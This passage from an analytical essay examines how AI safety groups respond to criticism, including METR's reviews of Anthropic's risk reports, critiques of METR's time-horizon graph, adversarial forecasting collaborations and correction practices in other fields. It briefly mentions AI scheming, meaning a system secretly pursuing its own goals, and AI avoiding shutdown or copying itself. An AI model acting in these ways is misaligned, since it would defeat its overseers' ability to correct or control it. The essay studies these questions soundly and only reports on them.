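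METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and months of use without any report that the model had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, so quoting only the agreement leaves out the most important criticism. An assessor can also check whether Anthropic's later surveys follow METR's advice to add an option for very low probabilities, ask more people and use more neutral wording.

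Two reviews from the autumn show why a reader should consider both how much the reviewers saw and how much the company cut. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic again had a veto, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR saw far more private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still share its overall conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. A reader who considered only the cuts would prefer the first review,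 although its reviewers had seen much less.

METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic in a separate review (2026) that drew on private data and covered the pages on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed.

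### A criticism contest and an annual vote

In 2022 a contest offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism's ideas and organisations. CEA supported the contest, and the money came through the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Entrants chose their own targets, worked mainly from public material and submitted more than 300 entries. Judges drawn largely from the movement picked the winners. One top prize went to Jennifer Lin's review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when AI would transform the world. Of the top winners, Lin's entry was the closest to a red-team review of AI risk research.

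Another entrant, writing under the pen name Sven Rone, warned about the movement's dependence on FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. That entry won nothing, and FTX collapsed about six weeks after the judges announced the winners. Rone warned of conflicts of interest but didn't predict the fraud, so the lack of a prize doesn't prove that the judges were avoiding the subject. A prize would probably have changed little anyway, because the organisers couldn't make anyone answer the criticism or act on it.

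LessWrong's annual review has the advantage of hindsight, because users nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year. Its purpose is to select posts that "have most stood the test of time", according to a notice under *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which was still too recent to qualify. By the time users vote, other researchers have had a chance to try an idea, and its author can add a review admitting what went wrong.

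Voters choose the best posts and needn't comment on the rest. A post that nobody nominates may be wrong or just dull, and it stays online without a warning either way. Voters also judge posts one at a time, so a mistaken agenda can produce several winners. To learn anything about an agenda, an assessor would have to collect the reviews of all its posts, then count how many identify a specific error and how many led the author to revise something.

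### What insiders criticise when someone asks

In 2024 an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts whether the field had made any big mistakes or was making any now. Nine thought it had relied too much on abstract arguments, and eight called it too insular. Six criticised how it communicates with the public. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, though concern about safety had helped motivate all three. One of the five, Daniel Filan, asked what people would think if climate activists had founded the three biggest oil companies. Four respondents thought too many people deferred to a few leaders.

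Insiders will therefore criticise central parts of their field when asked, including its relationship with the companies that employ many of them. But the numbers are hard to interpret. Not every interview covered every topic, so "nine" means at least nine, and the other eight didn't necessarily disagree. The question was also only about mistakes. Some complaints conflict. Four respondents thought some people in the field expressed views that were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger thought people were too timid about saying that AI might take over.

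Nobody tested the complaints, so the list isn't a review. Evan Hubinger, for example, defended the early theoretical work by saying that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. A commenter on LessWrong replied that some experiments were possible much earlier, such as searching for ways to beat strong Go programs, which researchers could have started soon after an open one came out in 2017. A reviewer would then choose a particular agenda, find out which experiments its researchers could have run each year, and ask why they hadn't. Two interviewees directed the complaint at MIRI's idealised models of agency. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had investigated much the same worry eight years earlier by reading particular papers and discussing them with MIRI before a funding decision.

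### Whether commissioned criticism is harmless

Some people suspect that organisations commission criticism only when they expect it to be harmless. An organisation can choose friendly reviewers and a safe topic, publish the result after the decision has been made, and then cite the review as proof of its openness. The four kinds of review above differ in how easily this could happen:

| Review | Who arranged it | Who risked losing something | What changed |
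|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's papers, 2016 | A possible funder | MIRI | A grant $1 million a year smaller, for one year |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Two expected changes of wording |
| Criticism contest, 2022 | People within the movement | Whomever entrants criticised | Prizes for entrants |
| LessWrong's annual review | The forum | Authors, in reputation | Rankings and public comments |

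Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a related argument about METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 staff and that Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time. METR has also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme.

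METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Even without payment, METR can't do this work unless Anthropic gives it access. Gyges is right that METR's position is much weaker than a bank supervisor's.

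METR's criticisms were substantive, though. In May it told readers that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its conclusion, and in November it disagreed about the warning threshold and disclosed the redactions. Both times it also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. That agreement can't settle the dispute, because an honest reviewer would also agree if the company was right. A better test would be a case in which METR thought the risk was high and Anthropic wanted to proceed.

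Some commissioned reviews have changed funding, as the one in 2016 did, and defenders of such reviews can point to this. But Open Philanthropy, unlike Anthropic, was reviewing someone else's work to decide how to spend its own money, so reviewers unlikely to find fault would have been useless to it. Even so, the reviewers' findings didn't determine the grant. Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose $500,000 partly for the signal that figure would send. The 2016 case therefore supports reviews that a funder commissions before it decides, but it offers little reassurance about those that a company arranges for its own reports.

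A company would be in MIRI's position if someone else commissioned the review and could act on the result. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and he recommended that it at least request one next time.

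## How to measure engagement with critics

Somebody asked for the reviews in the previous section. Most criticism arrives uninvited, from a blogger, a rival researcher or a commenter on a forum, and the people it concerns can ignore it at little cost. An assessor can grade how they respond on a five-level scale:

| Level | Response | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reply | Nobody from the group responds in public within six months |
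| 1 | Dismissal | A reply rejects the critique but skips its strongest point, perhaps by answering a minor one or questioning the critic's motives |
| 2 | Answer | A reply gives reasons or evidence on the strongest point, whether or not it agrees |
| 3 | Conceded error | The group admits that a specific claim was wrong |
| 4 | Changed conclusion | The group also revises what depended on the claim and tells the original readers |

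To score a 4, the group has to publish its concession in a notice on the report itself or through the channel where it first publicised the claim. A concession in a comment thread isn't enough.

The scorer should identify the critique's strongest point before reading the reply, because a fluent reply can make whatever it addresses look central. Two people should do this separately and then score the reply separately. Since they will agree on some scores by luck, statisticians adjust their agreement with a measure called kappa:

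κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two scorers agree on 16 of 20 replies and would have agreed on 6 by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or 0.71. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 for a trial of a similar scoring scheme on eight alignment papers.

Groups sometimes change their work after a critique without mentioning the critic. Such changes belong in a separate column, because timing alone can't show that the critique caused them.

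### Choosing the critiques in advance

Famous critiques, like famous errors, are a poor sample. A critique often becomes famous when somebody answers it. The assessor should instead choose a group's main publications from a set period and look for critiques of each one in the same places, such as citing papers, forums, newsletters and the press. The assessor can drop critiques that dispute no specific claim, and should then draw at random from the rest, half from insiders and half from outsiders.

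An insider is anyone who works for, takes money from or regularly writes among the AI risk communities, regardless of where the criticism appears. For METR's time horizons, the inside half might include the forum post *How to game the METR plot*. The post points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the best models' time horizons were in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public, so a company could train for them, even unintentionally. The outside half might include Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, discussed below.

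Sampling equal numbers of critiques from insiders and outsiders allows a comparison that a simple random sample might not, because insiders probably write most of the detailed critiques. An assessor needs about 40 critiques from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that a group answers 60% of insiders but only 30% of outsiders. Smaller samples can still show how a group replies, but not whether it favours insiders. Before recording that a group did not reply to a critique, the assessor should ask the group whether it replied somewhere else.

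### Allowing for critiques that are wrong

A higher score isn't always better. If a critique is mistaken, the best response scores a 2, and a group that concedes the point has introduced an error. Someone with no stake in the dispute should judge whether the critique's strongest point is right, wrong or undecided, again before reading the reply. If the point is right, the response should score a 3 or a 4, depending on whether any conclusion rested on the error. If it's undecided, a 2 is enough, though a reply that also names evidence that would settle the question is better.

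Suppose a group receives 20 critiques from insiders, 12 of them right, and 20 from outsiders, 6 of them right. It concedes half of the valid critiques from each source, 6 from insiders and 3 from outsiders. The raw concession rates are 30% for insiders and 15% for outsiders, a gap that could be mistaken for prejudice but arises because more of the insiders' critiques were right.

An assessor's judgement of a critique can also change. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who used METR's trend to argue that very powerful AI would arrive before 2030. The critic later added a note at the top: "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" An assessor who accepted the critique in 2025 would have marked those people down for refusing to concede. Assessors should therefore date their judgement of each critique and recheck it before publishing scores.

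### The charge of insularity

Comparing insiders with outsiders matters because AI safety researchers are often accused of listening mainly to each other. According to Transformer's article on the field's insularity, researchers, funders and company staff are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where they often live together, date each other and work in the same few buildings. Many of the non-profits also depend on donors tied to effective altruism. The article warns that in such a bubble "groupthink may be mistaken for truth", and a few ideas can dominate the field's priorities.

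Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream venues and so reinvented existing methods. Another group of researchers compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research of fifty years ago. They argued that a small, overlapping set of authors who all worried about rogue AI would be prone to over-interpret behaviour that seemed to confirm their fears.

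In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their opening scenario, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and only later notices that one community has shaped all these decisions. They also argue that the community's influence has persisted despite criticism.

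That describes how beliefs spread, and true beliefs can spread this way too. The criticism bears on self-correction only if the same process keeps objections out. Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers offers a little evidence on this. Nine papers discussed their limitations, which is much easier than getting someone else to test the result, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Only one person scored the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such checks could be as high as about 28%.

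Defenders of the field reply that close ties save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to work with someone he knew than to check a stranger. Peer review also has serious faults. Reviewing for computer science conferences is hard and unpaid, and so many reviewers have ChatGPT do it that one major conference has publicly condemned the practice.

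Their other reply is that anyone can object on the forums. The Transformer article itself credits LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum with fast, detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely match. For example, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked insiders to refute his view that Open Philanthropy had based its funding on the mistaken belief that powerful AI was decades away. Several people with direct knowledge replied. A researcher whose group Open Philanthropy had funded wrote that its staff had refused to tell him their views, to avoid influencing grantees. Someone who had worked on a report suggesting faster progress confirmed that the report's basic model existed by December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. A journal would be unlikely to gather such evidence so quickly through its letters page.

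These replies show that the field has plenty of internal criticism, but the charge is about criticism from outsiders. When someone posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, the few comments were about long paragraphs and formatting, and one commenter couldn't find the main point. Nobody discussed whether the argument was right, so the thread scores 1 at best on the engagement scale. One post that few people read is weak evidence, but a sample of 40 outside critiques would show whether this response was typical.

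### Who writes papers with whom

AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems, often criticise each other's priorities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) has the largest relevant dataset, used to measure how often the two groups write papers together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors in a similar way and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

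They found that 83.1% of ties joined authors in the same group. Of the ties involving safety authors, 73.5% were with other safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the groups counts only once overall but lowers both groups' percentages. The three figures imply that, of every 1,000 ties, about 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between them. This is more separation than chance would produce, since random pairing would have put only about half of the ties within a group.

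The separation between safety and ethics researchers is probably less complete than the headline figure makes it look. Those figures fit together exactly if every tie involves just two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network matched both safety and ethics keywords. The calculation therefore seems to have left these mixed authors out or assigned each to one side. Either way, Roytburg and Miller overstate the result when they describe over four-fifths of collaborations as between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

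They also stress that few people connect the groups. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in any such network have many co-authors. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

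Co-authorship is weak evidence of how either group treats criticism, since people can answer an opponent carefully without writing a paper together. The study also omits preprints, forum posts and company reports, where much AI risk research appears. It does make one part of the charge more plausible, because if safety researchers rarely work with ethics researchers, they have fewer chances to hear objections before they publish.

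### "Against the METR graph"

Many people cite METR's time-horizon graph as evidence that AI will soon do much of the work humans do. Witkin's article, which Transformer had published by 21 January 2026, argues that the graph supports almost no conclusion about this.

Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, few punish a single mistake, and none involves working with or against anyone else. METR's original paper, since retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), had already listed these differences and rated the tasks on 16 signs of "messiness". Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline. The paper reported that performance on messy tasks was lower but had improved at a similar rate.

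His more serious objection concerns the humans, whom METR's staff recruited mainly through their own professional networks. The 97 tasks that supplied most of the longer times had only 286 successful attempts between them, or about three per task by Witkin's estimate. But 21 of those tasks had no usable human time and relied on researchers' estimates, so the others averaged nearly four attempts each.

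METR also paid these people by the hour, which Witkin calls bizarre in a study of how long work takes. It offered bonuses for success and for the fastest time, but he argues that the average participant would still have earned more by going slowly. That isn't certain. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour would earn an extra $320 for the fastest time. Finishing an hour sooner would cost them $80 in wages, so hurrying would pay if it raised their chance of winning that bonus by more than 25 percentage points. It would pay more often if they could spend the spare hour on another task. Kwa and colleagues had noticed people giving up early to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

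METR itself also found evidence that the human times are too long. Its staff watched 50 recordings and found that, on short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. One fix took an engineer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Kwa and colleagues concluded that a time horizon corresponds to the work of someone new to a project. Witkin argues that employers would compare AI with someone who knows the job, so the graph exaggerates what AI can replace.

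One bias has the opposite effect and makes the recorded times too short. METR counted only successful attempts, which excludes people who failed and might have needed much longer. On many long tasks, more than half of the attempts failed. Kwa and colleagues disclosed this too, but nobody has measured the net effect of all these biases.

Witkin also estimates that almost two-thirds of the 97 tasks were at risk of contamination, meaning that the models might have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. METR groups these tasks into 46 families. Witkin identified 35 of the families and found that 21 of those, or 60%, carried this risk. The share of tasks at risk may differ from the share of families.

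#### What METR answered and changed

METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, though Witkin acknowledges that individual researchers there had written long comments on the work's limitations. On 22 January, METR published a note on the limitations of time horizons by Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors. The note, which METR's index describes as a response to misinterpretations, doesn't mention Witkin. Kwa warned about imprecision and conceded that top engineers would be faster than the people METR had timed, and that the tasks with human times had only a few each.

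Kwa stood by the trend, which Witkin had also attacked. Many of Witkin's readers had told him that if all the human times were too long by the same factor, the rate of progress would not change. Witkin replied that the factor probably differs, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Kwa answered that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with length would barely change the doubling time.

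The task times span a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If they are accurate for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true range is a factor of 1,000, or about 10 doublings. A doubling time of seven months would then become roughly nine, so progress would be slower than METR reported but still fast. The recent part of the trend is less secure. Kwa reported a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

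Witkin's criticism of METR's error bars was partly wrong. He wrote that they ignore uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, which is true of the intervals around METR's results. But Kwa and colleagues had separately varied every task's length at random, in line with the spread in human times, and found that this had little effect on the predicted date when AI could handle month-long tasks. That test covers only random error, so it can't detect the systematic bias that worried Witkin most.

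On its results page, which went online on 6 February 2026, METR explains that its human times are probably too long for experts, and compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. In March, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark. This supports Witkin's complaint about automatic scoring. The enlarged task set of late January doesn't count as an answer to Witkin, because Kwa's note mentions plans for it. The March correction to METR's curve fitting doesn't count either, because Witkin hadn't raised that problem.

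| Witkin's objection | What METR had already disclosed | Later response | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are unrealistic | Five differences from real work; lower scores on messy tasks | Kwa's note; the March finding on rejected code | 2 |
| Human times are too long | Contractors much slower than maintainers | Results page calls the times likely overestimates | 3 |
| The bias varies, so the trend is unreliable | A test for random error only | Kwa's argument from the range of task lengths | 2 |
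| Hourly pay and recruitment through staff | Pay and recruitment methods | None in Kwa's note or on the results page | 0 |
| Models may have seen the solutions | Which tasks had public solutions | None in Kwa's note or on the results page | 0 |

The point in the third row is the strongest because it would undermine the trend, so METR gets a 2 overall. METR also retitled its paper to specify "software" tasks, which partly addresses Witkin's complaint that METR had described its results too broadly. METR hasn't credited any of these changes to him.

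The same scale applies to Witkin's own replies. In the comments at Transformer, a reader argued that the graph must contain some information and asked him for concrete predictions. Witkin said he might write some if he had time. He insisted that "the proper update is zero", though he allowed that the graph was decent evidence that AI was improving at software engineering. The reader also cited a METR study that found similar trends in other fields. Witkin answered that those benchmarks had the same faults, including guessed human times, and so couldn't confirm each other. That is a proper answer and earns a 2. His case against reading the graph's hours literally is strong, but he hasn't shown that the trend contains no information.

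### Disagreement that survives good engagement

Witkin and METR exchanged arguments for a few weeks at most. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged a longer exchange in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

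Their views hardly changed. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's small drop was partly due to outside events, since three of the six who lowered their estimates cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

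The best question they found for both groups was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar body would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Other questions mattered mostly to one side. The concerned group's top questions tended to be about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Whether their own peers would change their minds was highly informative for both groups, which gives some support to the charge of insularity against the sceptics as well as the concerned group.

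The institute found moderate evidence that neither side was refusing to listen, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed on more than one would expect from the headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They differed mostly about speed. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

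People who start far apart can respond correctly to the same evidence and stay far apart. Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The group that starts at 20% should move to 33%, and the group that starts at 0.12% should move to 0.24%, so the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to 33. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The participants probably couldn't have shown each other evidence that strong in eight weeks.

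Persistent disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a refusal to correct. A better test is whether people change their forecasts as they said they would once the outcome of an event is known. The institute gives an example of a concerned forecaster at 25% who would drop to 6.2% if a certain event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The forecaster gives the event a 20% chance, so the weighted average of the two figures is 25%. If the event happens and the forecaster stays at 25% without explanation, an assessor has found a real failure. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, so anyone who saves the participants' stated conditions can run this test then.

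AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" are widely read and opposed accounts of AI's future. The first describes AI transforming the world within a few years, while the second predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. In July 2025, writers from both spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement, including that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for secret, rapid gains in AI capability.

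The two sides still disagree about what limits progress. AI 2027 predicts rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the need for real-world feedback and the slow adoption of technology to limit that acceleration. The statement isn't yet a full adversarial collaboration because that requires a test, and Kapoor and colleagues were still working on measures that could distinguish the two futures early. It is a good example of level 2 on both sides, because each side states the other's position in terms the other accepts.

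An assessor should score predictions that opponents share like any other forecast, because both sides can be wrong. For example, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with that prediction, at least in mathematics.

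## How AI risk communities compare with other fields

A group that answers half of the valid criticisms it receives could be unusually open or unusually stubborn, depending on how often researchers in other fields answer theirs. A fair comparison with another field covers the same kind of claim at the same stage of publication and uses rates instead of counts.

Comparisons of withdrawal rates between fields can mislead when the rates come from different stages of publication. Three figures could each be mistaken for the withdrawal rate in AI research. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that authors withdrew 25.2% of the papers under review in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) put the rate at 1.3% for the main machine-learning category on the preprint server arXiv. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues,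 2025) reports that journals in electrical engineering and computer science retracted 0.34% of their papers from 2000 to 2024. The ICLR papers were withdrawn before publication, and 84% of them had review scores in the bottom half, so most of their authors were probably avoiding a rejection. Only the arXiv and journal figures concern work that readers might already have relied on.

Counts of withdrawn papers can also mislead, because machine learning and computer vision have more of them on arXiv than almost any other category but also have far more papers. Rao and colleagues give withdrawal rates of 4.7% for combinatorics and 8.0% for differential geometry, several times the rate for machine learning. A broken proof is easier to recognise than a weak experiment, so these higher rates don't necessarily mean that mathematicians are careless. The percentages themselves look high, since dividing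 just over 14,000 withdrawn papers by arXiv's 2.5 million gives about 0.6% overall, less than half of any rate quoted here. The ranking of fields is therefore safer to use than the percentages.

Retractions can also reflect different kinds of failure in different fields. In human-computer interaction, journals have retracted about 9% of papers. Nearly all the retracted papers are in one subtopic, AI-enhanced learning, where Zhou and colleagues' figures imply a retraction rate of about 35%. Zhou and colleagues link the recent surge in retractions mainly to organised fraud, such as fake peer review and paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated articles). Retractions for fraud are weak evidence of how a field handles honest mistakes, which is the main question for AI risk research.

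Preprints are a closer match, because many AI risk papers are on arXiv, where authors decide whether to withdraw their work. About 40% of arXiv withdrawals are for critical errors, such as a flawed proof or a wrong analysis. That is a little over 20 in every 10,000 papers, compared with about 12 in 10,000 that journals retract for any reason. So authors do voluntarily withdraw mistaken work, but rarely, and they often explain it badly. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used an AI model to read the 6,018 comments on these withdrawals, and the model classified only 2,190 as clearly specifying the error.

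Researchers usually correct a preprint by posting a revised version. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) recommends this for ordinary corrections and treats formal withdrawal as occasional. So an AI risk group that revises its preprints but never withdraws one is following normal practice, provided that readers can see what changed.

### Admitting one's own mistakes

The Loss-of-Confidence Project, which published the 13 statements in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, is the nearest thing psychology has to a shared mistake log. To contribute, an author had to have lost confidence in a study's main result, mostly because of problems in its design or analysis, and had to accept responsibility for those problems. In one statement, Julia Strand explains that a programming error delayed the timer in one condition of her experiment and produced the effect she reported. Simine Vazire, who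 advocates observable indicators, admits that she ran many more analyses than she reported in a 2010 article and picked the most striking results.

An anonymous survey for the project suggests how many such statements are missing. Of 316 scientists, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure. Those who had lost confidence described the case for which they felt most responsible, and only 17% of these cases (about 24 of 139) were on the public record. Most of those 24 scientists had disclosed the problem in a later paper, a talk or on social media, and the original article doesn't link to any of these.

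Respondents who had stayed silent could give several reasons:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

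Some of these obstacles should be smaller in AI risk research, because anyone can publish a doubt on a forum and state how sure they are. Concern for co-authors' feelings is at least as big an obstacle, and probably a bigger one, because colleagues often share houses and funders.

The survey's percentages don't describe scientists in general, because the organisers recruited through Twitter, Facebook groups and mailing lists, some of them devoted to research methods. People who already worried about errors may have been more likely to answer. Only 37% of respondents said they worked in a psychology department, and 43% named no department. The 44% is a share of researchers, not of false results, and someone who doubts one paper out of a hundred counts the same as someone who doubts all of them.

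Alex Turner's log and Redwood Research's retrospective are the same kind of admission as the 13 statements. They show that AI safety researchers sometimes admit their doubts publicly, but nobody can say whether they do so more often than psychologists, because nobody knows how many others have private doubts. Sending the same anonymous questions to the staff of the main AI risk groups would cost very little and give a direct comparison.

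Formal correction notices give readers less information than one might expect. *Correction notices in psychology* (Heyman and Maerten, 2020) covers 214 notices that three journals published between 2010 and 2018. Many corrected only an author's name, an affiliation or a reference. Some results changed in 65 notices, of which only 3 said that the main conclusion also changed, 33 said that it still held, and 29 didn't say either way.

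Some of those reassurances came from a default sentence that *Frontiers in Psychology* gave its authors, which states that the error does not change the article's conclusions. Of the journal's 16 notices with changed results, 14 included that claim. Across the three journals, the new numbers weakened the original conclusion about twice as often as they strengthened it (151 times against 73), though in more than half of cases Heyman and Maerten couldn't tell. About 85% of the notices left out who had found the error. METR's correction of its time horizons also left this out, but it was more informative than most of these notices because METR later published old and new figures for every model.

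Heyman and Maerten studied what the notices contain, but not whether anyone reads them. Evidence from medicine gives some reason to doubt that people do. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found that finding a correction's text takes time and effort even when it is free, and that the database record often doesn't indicate what was wrong. It recommends that journals update the online article itself and add a note saying so. Web publishers can do this more easily than journals, so an AI risk group has little excuse for putting a correction where readers of the original won't see it.

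Psychology publishes roughly one correction for every 100 articles. That rate depends on both how many errors there are and how willing people are to fix them. A better benchmark is the share of known errors that somebody corrects. In one check that Heyman and Maerten describe, 24 of 35 articles in the journal *Cognition* contained a number that other researchers couldn't reproduce from the authors' data. Three teams of authors proposed corrections, only one of which had appeared by 2020. The errors didn't seem to affect the conclusions, which may be why the other teams didn't propose any.

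Biomedical publishers did better with more serious problems. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* identified 243 articles on brain haemorrhage with suspect images. By July 2025, publishers had corrected 55 and retracted 19, about 30% of the total. In one case, a publisher replaced the image without saying so and added a notice only after the researchers complained. If an auditor reports errors of similar seriousness to an AI risk group and it fixes half of them, the auditor can reasonably say that the group did better than these publishers.

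### Who can force a correction

Of the three fields compared here, machine learning has the weakest formal procedures for correcting errors. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that its conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after accepting it, and no way to attach an erratum. Nobody can compel authors to withdraw a paper, and even authors who admit a mistake rarely withdraw theirs. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where an argument's success may depend on how many followers the critic has. *Position* proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track, in which conferences would review and publish challenges to earlier papers, including authors' challenges to their own.

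One of their examples bears directly on AI alignment. A common way to improve a language model's output is to generate n answers and keep the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers gave a formula for how far this moves the output away from the original model's:

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

They presented this formula as an equality, but other researchers later proved that it gives only an upper bound. If a model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Researchers had meanwhile used the formula to study what happens when developers optimise a model too hard against an imperfect score. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had checked whether the correct calculation changed those results.

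The proposal has weaknesses as evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their observations are anecdotes, because there is little peer-reviewed research on criticism after publication. Several of them also wrote refutations that they cite as examples, so they would benefit from the proposed track. They show that uncorrected errors occur at the top conferences but can't say how often.

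NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, published the proposal in its own 2025 position paper track. The nearest thing to a result came the following year, when NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge would become an official track. The challenge had invited researchers to repeat published work since 2018, and the new track's papers were to be presented in Sydney from 6 December 2026. The announcement doesn't mention the proposal, so the proposal may have had no influence. The new track is also narrower than the proposal in one respect. Schaeffer and colleagues had avoided the word "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible while the interpretation of it is wrong. The track gives critics a place to publish, but the announcement doesn't provide for a notice on the paper they criticise.

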